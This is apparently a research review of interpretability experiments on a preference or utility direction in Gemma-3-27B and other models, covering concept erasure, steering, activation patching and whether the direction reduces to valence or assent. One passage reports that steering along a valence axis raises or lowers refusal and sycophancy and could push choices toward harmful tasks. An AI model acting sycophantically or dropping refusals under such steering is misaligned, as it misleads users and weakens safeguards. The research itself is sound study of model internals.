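In the earlier test, Gilg and colleagues used iterated projection, repeatedly removing a probe's direction from recorded activations and fitting a new probe. Scaling the first probe's weights to length 1 gives w₀, and each activation h becomes h₁ = h − (w₀·h) w₀. A probe fitted to h₁ gives w₁, which is at right angles to w₀, and further rounds give w₂ and so on. After w₀ was removed, later probes could still predict on familiar topics, but their predictions collapsed on left-out ones, so Gilg and colleagues attribute the later directions to topic-specific confounds.

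Another of their results complicates that conclusion. They used the first three directions to score tasks under about 20 persona prompts and compared the scores with each persona's own utilities. The median correlation was 0.58 for w₀ and 0.55 for w₁. The third direction reached about 0.50 for personas with positive tastes, but only 0.16 for those whose prompts inverted the usual preferences. A fixed topic detector could score fairly well on personas that share most of the model's usual tastes, so the medians don't prove that w₁ tracks value. But w₁ is an obvious candidate for a second direction that carries value, and Gilg and colleagues say that preference shifts between personas involve at least two dimensions.

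This procedure was run only on recorded activations. To test whether Gemma needs these directions, an experimenter would have to remove all of them at once while it makes choices.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced that kind of test, which removes a property by iterated projection and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Jiang explains why removing one direction is not enough. Suppose a model stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. The model then fails if later layers use the first copy, even though the information is still there, and behaves as before if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

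Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, or combining a sequence of permutations. On these two tasks, removing the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. This reduced above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Gemma's result resembles what Jiang found after removing only the probe's direction, so it doesn't show that Gemma chooses without linearly readable utility.

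The matched random subspaces are an essential control, because removing many directions can harm a model regardless of what those directions encode. In a bracket-counting task, removing 100 random directions reduced performance by between 31% and 64%, so Jiang compared the networks with 32 directions removed instead. The larger test also doesn't always show an effect. In one run of the odd-or-even task, a new probe performed at chance after 23 directions were removed, but the network still solved the task. It must have used information in a form or place that the probe couldn't read.

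Iterated projection is also a blunt tool. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that it makes random changes to the activations along with the intended ones, and that the two alternatives in their title are more precise. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that makes the covariance between the activations and a concept exactly zero. For a single number such as utility, with c = Cov(h, u) and w = Σₕ⁻¹c, it comes to

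h → h − [w·(h − h̄) / (w·c)] c.

LEACE measures the activations along the probe's weights w but subtracts along the covariance c. Plain removal uses w for both, which leaves part of c in place that a new probe can detect. In the earlier two-class example, plain removal left a mean difference of (0.69, 0.46), whereas LEACE leaves none. Once the covariance is zero, the best least-squares probe gives every task the same score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes LEACE as the eraser of this linear form with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

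The many directions found by iterated projection might therefore reflect how little each step removes, and not many separate stores of utility. An experimenter who already knows each task's utility, as Gilg and colleagues do, could use an even more precise version from the same paper:

h → h − [(u − ū) / Var(u)] c.

For a task one unit above the average utility, the intervention subtracts the difference that one unit of utility typically makes to the activations, and it leaves the activations for an average task unchanged.

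With 4,000 tasks and 5,376 dimensions, an unpenalised fit of either formula to Gemma can erase utility perfectly on the tasks used for fitting but poorly on new ones. The experimenter would need more tasks or a regularised covariance, and would have to compute the covariance at the tokens where the direction is removed. Both formulas also leave nonlinear information about utility in place.

### Which cases remain

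Gemma's choices kept following value without w, so w is not the only carrier of value. Steering had already shown that w is not a correlate that nothing downstream uses, and the probe's accuracy shows that w is not purely idle. Of the four kinds of direction set out earlier, the remaining possibility is that w is one of several redundant carriers, possibly a minor one.

The direction w could also be a mixture of a correlate and an idle direction. Removing w would then disturb the idle part only slightly, while steering would push it hard. To distinguish a mixture from a redundant carrier, an experimenter could first erase the utility information outside w. If w is a redundant carrier, Gemma should still choose as before, and its choices should change only when w is removed as well. If w is a mixture, the first erasure should already change the choices, because they never depended on the value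 information in w.

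## Where in the model the options are compared

Gemma-3-27B still chooses tasks by value after a researcher removes the preference vector, so it must compare them partly through other information. To find where the comparison happens, Gilg and colleagues measured at each layer how well a probe predicts utility, how much steering shifts choices, and how often a vector transplanted from another prompt reverses a choice. The three measurements point to different layers as the site of the comparison.

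| Measurement | Tokens | Layers with the largest values |
|---|---|---|
| probe accuracy | end-of-turn token, one task in the prompt | L26–L35, peak at L32 |
| shift from steering | tokens of both tasks | L17–L26, peak at L23 |
| choices reversed by patching | end-of-turn token, two tasks in the prompt | L28–L34 |

These results are consistent because utility can remain decodable after the model has finished using it, but steering a task's tokens can only work while information from them still has to reach later tokens.

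### Layers that respond to steering

Gilg and colleagues' probe reads utility about as well at L23, the layer they steered, as their main probe does at L32, with a correlation of 0.874 at L23. The layers differ more in how strongly steering affects the model's choice. In the sweep that led the researchers to choose L23, this effect rose sharply from L17 and had collapsed above L35.

This sweep used a separate probe for each layer, so the steering direction changed along with the layer. The direction becomes stable only from about L26. Steering at L10 may therefore fail because the L10 probe picked out something descriptive, not because L10 is too early. Adding the L23 vector at L10 would help to separate these explanations, since a vector added at L10 stays in the residual stream unless later layers remove it.

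The upper end of the window is easier to interpret. A push on a task's tokens at L30 can affect the answer only through those tokens' keys and values in the layers above. If the relevant information about the task has already been copied to later tokens, the push comes too late to affect the answer.

The paper is inconsistent about which tokens the researchers steered. The main text describes steering the tasks' own tokens, while an appendix lists the end-of-turn token as the steering position. The main text must be right about the experiment that steers two tasks in opposite directions, because the prompt has only one end-of-turn token.

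A similar gap appears in a smaller model. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied whether Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, favours short-term or long-term options. Their probe was most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best from layer 19 to layer 22. At layer 22, steering multiplied the relative odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4. They suggest that the model is still forming its preference at layer 19 and has finished by layer 26, when a probe can read it easily but steering can't easily change it.

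They also patched the last token before the answer in a task where the model had to call a goal short-term or long-term. Patching had no effect up to layer 19, then its effect grew to about 80% of the full difference by layer 27. The task involves classification rather than choice, so the result supports only the general timing.

### Transplanting the end-of-turn token

Suppose a prompt lists a mathematics problem as Task A and a request for tips as Task B, and Gemma picks A. With the order reversed, it picks B, which is now the mathematics problem. A patch then copies the end-of-turn vector from the reversed prompt into the original. The patch flips the choice if Gemma now picks B in the original prompt and gives the tips.

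Gilg and colleagues did this for all 4,950 pairs of 100 tasks, in both orders, with five samples each. Patching every layer at once flipped 56.9% of the 9,611 orderings they could score. They also patched the line break after the end-of-turn token, but the effect disappeared when they left out the end-of-turn token.

The rate could fall short of 100% for at least two reasons. For a close pair, Gemma may pick whichever task comes first, so the donor and the recipient choose the same slot and the transplanted vector does not push the choice toward the other slot. The tokens after the patch can also attend to the recipient's own tasks through the KV cache.

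Patching the end-of-turn token one layer at a time shows at which layers it affects the choice. On 932 orderings per layer, the flip rate was near zero up to L24, rose between L25 and L27, stayed above half from L28 to L34 and dropped to near zero at L35. A patch at L20 probably fails because the donor's vector does not contain the choice yet, and the later layers, which can still draw on the recipient's tasks, then write the recipient's own choice. A patch at L35 fails because the tokens that produce the answer have already read the information they use. A probe can still read utility at the end-of-turn token well beyond L35, where changing the token no longer affects the choice.

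Together with the steering window, this suggests a sequence. By about L23, each task's tokens carry something like a value. Between roughly L25 and L28, the end-of-turn token gathers a result from those tokens, and later tokens read that result before L35. Gilg and colleagues call their evidence that the end-of-turn token stores the result tentative. But steering the tasks stops working well at about the depth where patching the end-of-turn token starts to work, which supports the sequence.

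The sequence doesn't show where the model compares the tasks. It can't do so at Task A's tokens, because they come before Task B. It could gather the two values separately and compare them at the end-of-turn token, or it could compare the tasks while it reads Task B and pass on only the winner. To test this, an experimenter could transplant the vectors over Task B's tokens from a prompt with the same Task B but a different Task A. If those tokens hold only Task B's value, the choice should hardly change.

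### A slot or a task

The transplanted vector could encode "pick the second task" or "pick the mathematics problem". Gilg and colleagues tried to separate these signals on 200 orderings, again patching all layers. With the original tasks in the recipient, about 84% of choices flipped. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, about 31% flipped. When they kept the tasks but changed the labels from Task A and Task B to Task 1 and Task 2, about 75% flipped.

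They attribute the 31% to a position signal, which persists when the tasks change, and the further 53 percentage points to a task signal, which works only if the preferred task is one of the options. They say flips are reliable with the original tasks because the two signals agree.

However, the two signals conflict when the donor has the same tasks in reverse order. In the example, the donor picked the mathematics problem in slot B, but the recipient has that problem in slot A. A signal for slot B would push the recipient to flip to B, while a signal for the mathematics problem would push it to stay with A. This conflict arises in every pair, because reversing the order always moves the chosen task to the other slot. So if Gemma prefers the same task in both orders, the 84% flip rate shows that a position signal had the stronger effect, and any task signal would have lowered the rate.

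Part of the drop to 31% could instead come from how the researchers counted flips. With unrelated tasks, the recipient may already have picked the donor's slot, and a position signal cannot flip that choice. If this was true of half the recipients and the count included them, a signal that works 84% of the time would flip only 42% of choices. The unrelated tasks may also have influenced the choice directly through the KV cache, or the position signal may depend on other details of the original prompt.

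*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of model behaviour, recommends comparing an intervention with a matched one at the same site that lacks the variable in question, because showing that a site matters does not show which variable it carries. For Gemma, this extra control could be patching from a donor with unrelated tasks that picked the same slot as the recipient. If that also flips choices, some of the measured effect comes from disruption.

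The result with renamed labels is more informative, because a vector that only promoted the letter "B" would not make the model answer "Task 2". Most of the signal therefore cannot be the answer symbol.

### From a position to an answer letter

In a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and work out which letter goes with it. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* using questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. They patched the last token between versions of a question that had the correct colour in different positions.

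In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the patch began to determine the answer at layer 24, mainly through a single attention head. Later layers raised the score of the chosen letter. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A, B, C or D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the prompt's letters only at layer 29. Patches that changed the symbols but kept the position of the answer also took effect at layer 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

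*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the same process as a pointer to a position, which the model later replaces with a letter. Using distributed alignment search, the paper locates the pointer first at the correct option's label and then at the final token. This method can also find pathways that a model does not normally use.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated an option's position from its letter without that method. They fitted probes to identify the winning option in science questions, then shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in the same order. At the line break after the last option, the probes still identified the winning option's position but no longer its letter. Close to the answer, the reverse was true.

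They also transplanted single components of the vector. At the line break that closes each option, a probe read whether that option was correct. The researchers copied this reading from the original prompt into a prompt where the answer had a different letter, matching options by letter, so that an option with the wrong text received the reading of a correct one. This moved the original letter's score 75% to 87% of the way back to its original value in Llama-3.2-3B, and 38% to 45% of the way in Qwen3-8B.

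When Wong and colleagues matched the options by text instead of by letter, the effect ranged from −28% to 5%. They conclude that this component is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that matching by text barely changes anything, because a correct option then receives the value from a correct option. The result from matching by letter is close to what the account of Gemma requires, which is that each option carries a score and a change of natural size in that score changes the answer. But the score here is for correctness, and a model may handle preferences differently.

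Transplanting the components that identified the winner's position was less effective. It had a negligible effect just after the last option and a large effect only at the final token before the answer. A model can therefore represent a winner early without that representation controlling the answer, perhaps because computation at later tokens can still use information directly from the options.

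Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, excluded the letter and measured how strongly the vectors at different tokens vary together in 14 models. Prompts with several options passed through a compressed stage before distinct relations between the options appeared. In Qwen2.5-7B, the compression was greatest at about 11% of the model's depth, while the correct answer was easiest to read at 74%. The measure is a correlation between tokens, so it does not show that the later layers compare the options.

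Eliasof also replaced one option's vectors with those of another text of the same length, kept its position and every other token fixed, and scored full texts instead of letters. The replacement became the top answer in about one in ten cases. A bias towards a letter can't explain this result, but the transplanted vectors contain the replacement's wording as well as any value, so the model may have given that text a higher probability simply because it could copy it.

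### Pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B

Bianco and Shiller looked for where in Gemma-2-9B stated pain and pleasure affect its decision. In their game, the model picked a number from 1 to 3 and scored that many points. Some prompts said that picking 3 would bring pain or that picking 2 would bring pleasure, and gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight descriptions, such as "mild".

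Without pain or pleasure, the model picked 3 in all 50 trials. When pain was rated on a numerical scale, it never picked 3 in 498 valid answers, even though the ratings started at 1. When pleasure was rated on a numerical scale, it picked 2 in 98% of valid answers, but when pleasure was described in words, it picked 3 in 397 of 400. The model therefore reacted to pain and pleasure, but these results show little sign that it weighed their intensity against the points.

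Bianco and Shiller's probes perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the first two layers, but they scored the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them. Their templates produce only 36 different prompts with pain or pleasure, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate 36 points under almost any labelling. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance, but only after they reversed its predictions. Since the words "pain" and "pleasure" alone distinguish the prompts, that score probably understates how well the wording predicts the label.

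The steering direction was the difference between the average activations on pleasure and pain prompts, and the outcome was the model's score for "2" minus its score for "3". This margin was 1.25 without steering, which corresponds to picking 2 over 3 about 78% of the time. Steering at the last token in layer 15 with a strength of +200 raised the margin to 2.19 (about 90%), and a strength of −200 lowered it to −0.31 (about 42%). Strengths between −2 and +2 had no visible effect. Steering along the difference between the two digits' output directions instead moved the margin by 50 to 59 points.

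The flat response to small pushes may come from rounding rather than a real threshold. All the published margins are multiples of 1/32, apart from rounding in the tables, which suggests low numerical precision. If the effect grew in proportion to the push, reaching 0.94 at 200, it would be about 0.01 at a push of 2, which is smaller than 1/32. The slopes listed for individual layers don't show whether there is a threshold, because each equals the effect at +200 divided by 200.

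At L13 the effect reversed. A push towards pleasure lowered the margin by 0.69, and a push towards pain raised it by 0.56. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the direction's role changes with depth. But they give no uncertainty estimates, the effect had its usual sign at L12 and L14, and a push this large may have unpredictable effects. *Negative Before Positive* reports that open models process negative outcomes mainly in early layers and positive outcomes in middle to late ones, which is another reason for caution about a single pain–pleasure direction.

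Steering the attention output at layer 14 had the strongest effect, moving the margin by +2.00 and −2.19. Steering the residual stream after the same layer moved it by +1.19 and −1.03. Attention adds its output to the residual stream, so the two interventions act at nearly the same place. Much of the difference probably comes from the steering directions, which the researchers computed separately for each site.

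Removing the direction at L15 lowered the margin by only 0.125, and replacing the entire vector with the average for pain or pleasure prompts left the margin unchanged. Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of 42 layers, so even L15 is little more than a third of the way through the model. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the end-of-turn token at a similar depth also had no effect. The choice may not have reached the last token by that depth.

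A more serious problem with the design is that pain attached to 3 and numerical pleasure attached to 2 both lead the model to pick 2, so swapping the pain representation for the pleasure one should not change the answer. On a pain prompt, making the activations look less like pain should remove the reason to avoid 3. The direction raises "2" instead, which fits the earlier concern that it may encode the digit as well as the feeling. Attaching pain and pleasure to each digit equally often would remove this confound.

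### Telling comparison from selection

Randomising the labels separates value from a particular symbol, but the model may still have finished comparing the options and stored only the winning position. One way to check is to change what the model must do with the same values. Suppose one prompt asks Gemma which task to complete and another asks which to skip, with the same tasks in the same order. If Gemma prefers Task A, it should answer A to the first prompt and B to the second. An experimenter could then transplant the end-of-turn vector from the first prompt into the second. Gemma would answer A if the vector stores the winning position, but would still answer B if it stores a ranking, because later tokens can still attend to the instruction to skip.

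Another test uses the strength of the preference, since a position signal need not differ between slight and strong preferences for Task A over Task B. An experimenter could collect prompts where the model chooses A, fit a probe at the end-of-turn token to the difference in utility, and transplant only the component along that probe into prompts where the choice is close. If the model compares values at that token, components from strong preferences should shift those choices more than components from slight ones.

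Delaying the answer would also help. In the work on Gemma, the model names its choice at the start of the reply, so a vector that controls the choice cannot be distinguished from one that controls only the next label. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), exchanging the full state at L20 of Qwen3.5-4B during step-by-step reasoning often changed the next answer the model mentioned, but changed its eventual answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the exchange. The experiment was exploratory and did not set in advance how small a change would count as no effect. The equivalent test for Gemma would be to patch the end-of-turn token, let the model discuss both tasks, and see whether it still chooses the donor's slot.

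## Whether the direction is only positive and negative feeling

Gemma-3-27B compares some property of the two tasks before it answers, and that property may be simpler than utility. Models tend to choose tasks that sound pleasant over tasks that sound nasty, so a probe fitted to choices could measure only how pleasant a task sounds. Researchers have found directions for positive and negative feeling, or valence, in several models without using any choice data. If the preference vector is one of these valence directions, steering along it shows that valence affects choices, and the results can be explained without a separate representation of what the model prefers.

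### The reduction claim

Let v be a valence direction and w the utility direction. The reduction claim has a part about prediction and a part about steering:

- a forecast of fitted utility from v·h gets no better when it also uses w·h;
- a push along w that leaves v·h unchanged does not shift choices.

The part about steering could hold even if the other part fails, because the reading along w might improve forecasts by including information about topics that no later layer uses.

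The claim also depends on what kind of positive and negative v captures. Researchers use "valence" for several quantities:

- *Sentiment* is the tone of a text.
- *Depicted valence* is how good or bad things are for someone the text describes.
- *Assent* is how far the model endorses a statement as true or right.
- *Wanting* is how strongly the model is inclined to choose an option, which is what fitted utilities measure.

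In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a message's tone differs from the valence of the situation it describes. A user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The message is equally cheerful whether the dose is 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the reading for "terrified" is higher at the dangerous dose. It also matters whose feeling the activations represent. Across eight prompts where the user's mood should differ from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between emotion readings at the end of the user's message and those just before the reply.

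Feeling and wanting differ in people too. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews the evidence that language models have states that function like pleasant and unpleasant feelings. He points out that liking and wanting depend on different brain networks in mammals, and that some people with addictions may strongly want something but enjoy it very little when they get it. A model could show a similar split without feeling anything. It might readily choose to write a sad eulogy but refuse to write a cheerful advertisement for a fake cure.

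### An axis for support, sentiment and truth

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the broadest case for a single evaluative direction. They gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked it to support or oppose each one or to rate it from 0 to 9. At each layer, they found the direction along which the activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and the activations' positions along it correlated with the model's answers at 0.892.

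Pushing the activations along this axis also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. Readings along the axis correlated at 0.964 with readings along an axis for the pleasantness of single words, and at 0.995 with those along an axis for whether statements about alphabetical order were true. Lu and colleagues call the original axis the valence–assent axis and conclude that the model uses one dimension to judge both what is good and what is true.

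These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the items fall into two groups, either pleasant and unpleasant words or true and false statements. Suppose every item scores +1 or −1 on both axes according to its group, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the axes is then 1/(1 + 0.04) = 0.96, even though they match only in how they separate the two groups. The steering result is better evidence of something shared. But supporting a statement, calling a headline positive and calling a claim true are all favourable verdicts, so the axis may encode the verdict the model is about to give rather than a feeling about the subject.

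Other results also fit better with the direction representing a verdict than a feeling. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, it often invented an argument for that answer, such as that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h".

They also had the model choose between two words in a neutral context. Steering strongly affected choices between valenced words such as "correct" and "incorrect" (slope 0.795), but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana" (slope 0.03, not significantly different from zero). Because the model answers with the word itself, a direction that promotes positive words would give the same result without affecting any preference. This weakens what otherwise seems to be direct support for the reduction claim, that the axis moves choices only when the options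 differ in feeling.

The null result for neutral words is also hard to interpret. If the push applies equally to both options, it should not shift the model's choice towards the apple or the banana. Gilg and colleagues could shift Gemma's choices between two benign tasks because they raised one task and lowered the other in the same prompt. A fair comparison would add the valence–assent axis over "apple" and subtract it over "banana".

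Gilg and colleagues' utility probe also scores true statements higher than false ones. They tested this with 500 true and 500 false commonsense statements that both of their models reliably judged correctly, and either asked the model to say each one or supplied it as the model's answer. The average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen-3.5-122B. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a random true statement would outscore a random false one 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

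So a probe fitted to choices between tasks also detects something like assent. This suggests that the direction is not just feeling in the narrow sense, since most commonplace facts are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It could still reduce to a broader axis like the one in Qwen2.5-14B. But the result may also reflect preference, because a model trained to be honest would choose to say true things over false ones. A probe on the text encoder separated the statements about as well, so much of the difference can be detected without any valuation by the chat model.

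### Emotion vectors and preferred activities

Sofroniew and colleagues come closer to testing whether feeling changes preferences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations vary strongly in neutral text. They did not use choices to build these vectors, so the vectors for positive and negative emotions are valence directions in the sense used here.

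The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each of the 64 activities in their preference test, and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words naming the activity. The activities' Elo scores correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" vector's activity and at −0.74 with the "hostile" vector's. Each emotion alone therefore accounts for about half of the variation in preference. A combination of emotions might account for more, but the researchers did not fit a utility probe to test how much the probe would add.

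For the steering test, they divided the activities into two groups of 32, added an emotion vector over the words of one group and repeated all the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. For an activity that was level with its rival, the Elo formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77 and 1 / (1 + 10^(303/400)) ≈ 0.15.

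The model would choose the activity 77% of the time with the blissful push and 15% of the time with the hostile one, compared with 50% without steering. These shifts are substantial, but the range of scores was much wider. An extra 212 points would raise the model's chance of choosing to help defraud elderly people over formatting data into tables from about 1% to only 3%. The steering strength was 0.5 across several middle layers, whereas pushes of 0.06 at a single layer almost completely controlled Gemma's choices. The models and vectors are too different to conclude that utility directions are more effective, but emotion vectors have not shown the same degree of control.

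Sofroniew and colleagues steered with 35 emotion vectors. Emotions whose readings best predicted preference also shifted it most when their vectors were added, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35. This is good evidence that the match between prediction and effect extends beyond a few emotions, but the vectors overlap, so these are not 35 independent tests. The largest component of variation among all the emotion vectors accounts for 26% of their variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. If that component alone moved choices, an emotion's predictive correlation and its steering effect would both depend on how much of the component its vector contains.

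On that account, valence would explain the whole pattern, as the reduction claim requires. But Williams notes that Sofroniew and colleagues never steered along the component. They also did not remove it from the emotion vectors to see whether what was left still shifted preferences. In a separate test of agentic behaviour, steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" had effects in the same direction, so valence doesn't explain everything these vectors do.

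Even a clean effect of valence on choices would not show that the utility direction w is only valence. Valence may be one of several inputs to utility, alongside usefulness, difficulty and whether the task is allowed. Steering with "blissful" over an activity's words would then raise the activity's utility and make the model choose it more often, even though w would still contain information that valence lacks. The claim that w is only valence needs evidence that steering along w changes choices only through valence.

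Valence can also affect choices by changing whether the model will do a task at all. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 211,000 texts with emotion labels to find axes for valence and for arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Steering a model along these axes changed the tone of its output, but also raised and lowered its rates of refusal and sycophancy. If steering along the valence axis makes a model choose a harmful task over a harmless one, it might do so by making refusal less likely rather than by making the harmful task seem more pleasant.

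### Success and other kinds of good

A direction can separate good from bad without representing either feeling or preference. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) describe an axis for how well things are going relative to a system's goals. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a text maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional associations (a ruler, a card index and a receipt) and got the same results after swapping the reward and penalty emoji.

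The researchers built one vector from moves that led to the reward and another from moves that led to the penalty, subtracting the average activation on other moves for each. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Outside the maze, the reward vector was more active when a model answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly than when it answered incorrectly, even when its confidence was the same. Steering with the penalty vector made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their own reasoning, refuse more often and express less confidence. This also happened in models that had never been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used an axis that already existed.

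Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis. Positive and negative emotions fall on opposite sides of it, so its results overlap with those for valence. But its cosine with the main component of the emotion vectors was only 0.12. These vectors come from differences between averages and, unlike probe weights, contain no corrections for noise. The low cosine is therefore fairly good evidence that emotion and success move activations in largely different ways, though some of the difference could come from features specific to the maze.

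The axis also differs from a utility direction. Han and colleagues read it at the move that reaches the reward or penalty and after feedback on an answer, and they report no separate value for each option in a choice. Williams draws a similar distinction using a chess player who calmly tracks how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. In comments on a summary of *How's it going?*, Han also wrote that he did not think the model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but had not tested this rigorously. If he is right, a model can represent reaching a reward as success without coming to prefer the rewarded thing in general.

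*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared moral, grammatical and economic value. Some models rated well-formed sentences as less grammatical when the sentences described moral wrongs, and rated objects as worth less when someone used them to cause harm. Removing the direction for moral value made the ratings of grammar and price more accurate.

That improvement suggests that models represent grammatical, monetary and moral value partly separately, and that moral value interferes with the other two. If all three depended on one direction, removing it should have damaged all three kinds of rating. Cho and colleagues studied ratings, so the same interference may not occur when models choose between tasks.

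The preference vector depends little on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Gilg and colleagues refitted both the utilities and the probe after leaving out each source of tasks in turn. Without the 400 training tasks from the source of harmful requests, the new direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the original. Leaving out 1,000 simple instructions changed the direction more, to a cosine of 0.705. Some of the tasks left after removing the harmful requests still involve ethical conflicts, so the test does not fully rule out that the vector is mainly a direction for moral disapproval or harm.

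### When preferences reverse

Personas with reversed preferences seem to offer a way to separate feeling from preference. The probe on Gemma scored harmful replies above harmless ones under the evil persona, which should not happen if it measured how nasty the text sounds. The separation between true and false statements also reversed when the prompt described a compulsive liar, going from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations at the end of the user's message.

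These reversals are evidence against the direction representing only sentiment or the depicted feelings of victims. They are much weaker evidence against it representing only the persona's own feelings, because the prompts describe preferences as feelings. The evil persona's prompt includes "You experience genuine pleasure when people suffer" and "Constructive tasks disgust you", and the liar's prompt ends with "Accuracy disgusts you". Gilg and colleagues' shorter prompts have the model adore cheese or find a topic painfully dull. A direction that represented only how pleasant a task would be for the character the model plays should also reverse in all these cases.

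Sofroniew and colleagues' results make this interpretation plausible. Emotion readings just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to represent the tone of its reply before it starts to write. Gilg and colleagues fit their probe close to the same position, where it could pick up this tone.

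The effects of some other prompts are harder to explain by feeling. Gilg and colleagues report that their lying prompts reversed the separation of true and false statements on Gemma. One of these prompts only orders the model to state the opposite of every fact, and doesn't mention enjoying lies or disliking the truth. On Qwen, the scores for partisan statements reversed between a prompt describing a progressive Democrat and one describing a conservative Republican. Those prompts mention the characters' beliefs but not what they enjoy. Persona-relative feeling could explain these results only if the model represents characters as enjoying saying what they are told to say or believe. Persona-relative assent is a simpler explanation, since the probe might track what the character would assert.

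Options that are unpleasant but chosen, or pleasant but rejected, would be more informative, but the existing examples are weak. In Bianco and Shiller's game, Gemma-2-9B almost always gave up a pleasure described in words for one extra point, but it may have ignored the description. In tests described in *AI Wellbeing* (2026), models could end conversations, and they were more likely to end the kinds that they said had made them less happy. Williams points out that this relation was much weaker in some models than in others. It is hard to tell whether the models with the weaker relation continued despite something like displeasure or had no such state.

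The same research shows that it matters how one measures feeling. Models rated how happy each conversation had made them on a scale from 1 to 7, and also chose which of two conversations had made them happier. According to Williams, the average correlation between these measures was 0.47 across 42 models. The measures agreed better in larger models, but a utility direction that adds nothing beyond one measure of feeling might still add a good deal beyond the other.

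### Removing each direction from the other

Comparing forecasts alone cannot settle whether the utility direction represents more than feeling, because two noisy readings of the same quantity predict it better together than either does alone. Suppose utility is only feeling, with a variance of 1, and the readings along v and w each equal it plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Either reading alone explains 1/1.5, or 67%, of the variation in utility. Averaging them halves the noise variance and explains 1/1.25, or 80%. The utility direction therefore adds 13 percentage points even though it represents nothing except feeling.

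The experimenter should therefore steer with what remains of each direction after removing the other. If v and w have length 1, the remainders are

w′ = w − (w·v) v and v′ = v − (w·v) w.

A push along w′ leaves the reading along v unchanged because w′·v = 0, and a push along v′ likewise leaves the reading along w unchanged. If the cosine between v and w is 0.6, w′ and v′ each have length 0.8. If the cosine is 0.95, their length is only 0.31, so a push along w that moved choices easily would contain only a small push along w′. If a push along w′ of that size failed to move choices, it would be little evidence that w′ has no effect. The experimenter would have to try larger pushes while checking that the model remained coherent.

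Readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, because natural activations don't vary equally or independently in all directions. A probe along w′ may therefore still pick up valence, so its accuracy can't show whether the utility direction is only valence. The steering test avoids this problem because it depends on what the push changes. Since probe weights may also work poorly for steering, the experimenter should repeat the test with Cov(h, u) in place of w and the difference in average activations between positive and negative texts in place of v.

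On options where feeling and preference diverge, the possible results are:

| Pushes along w′ | Pushes along v′ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| no effect | shift choices | the utility direction works through valence, as the reduction claim requires |
| shift choices | no effect | the utility direction moves choices without valence |
| shift choices | shift choices | both contribute to choices |
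| no effect | no effect | the part the directions share moves choices, and it could be feeling, assent or wanting |

The test also needs options for which feeling and choice differ, and persona prompts could create them by stating the two separately. One character might dread comforting grieving people but always choose to do it because they need help, while another enjoys gossip but always turns it down. For each option, the experimenter would measure how the model describes the character's feelings about it and how often the model chooses it, then keep the options where the two differ most. If a push along w′ made the first character more likely to choose the comforting task without making it describe the task as less dreadful, neither sentiment nor the persona's feelings could explain the effect.

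Assent needs its own control, because the character approves of the comforting task even while dreading it. The experimenter could fit a third direction to true and false statements, remove it from w too, and steer again. The results in *Negative Before Positive* suggest that valence may also need more than one direction.

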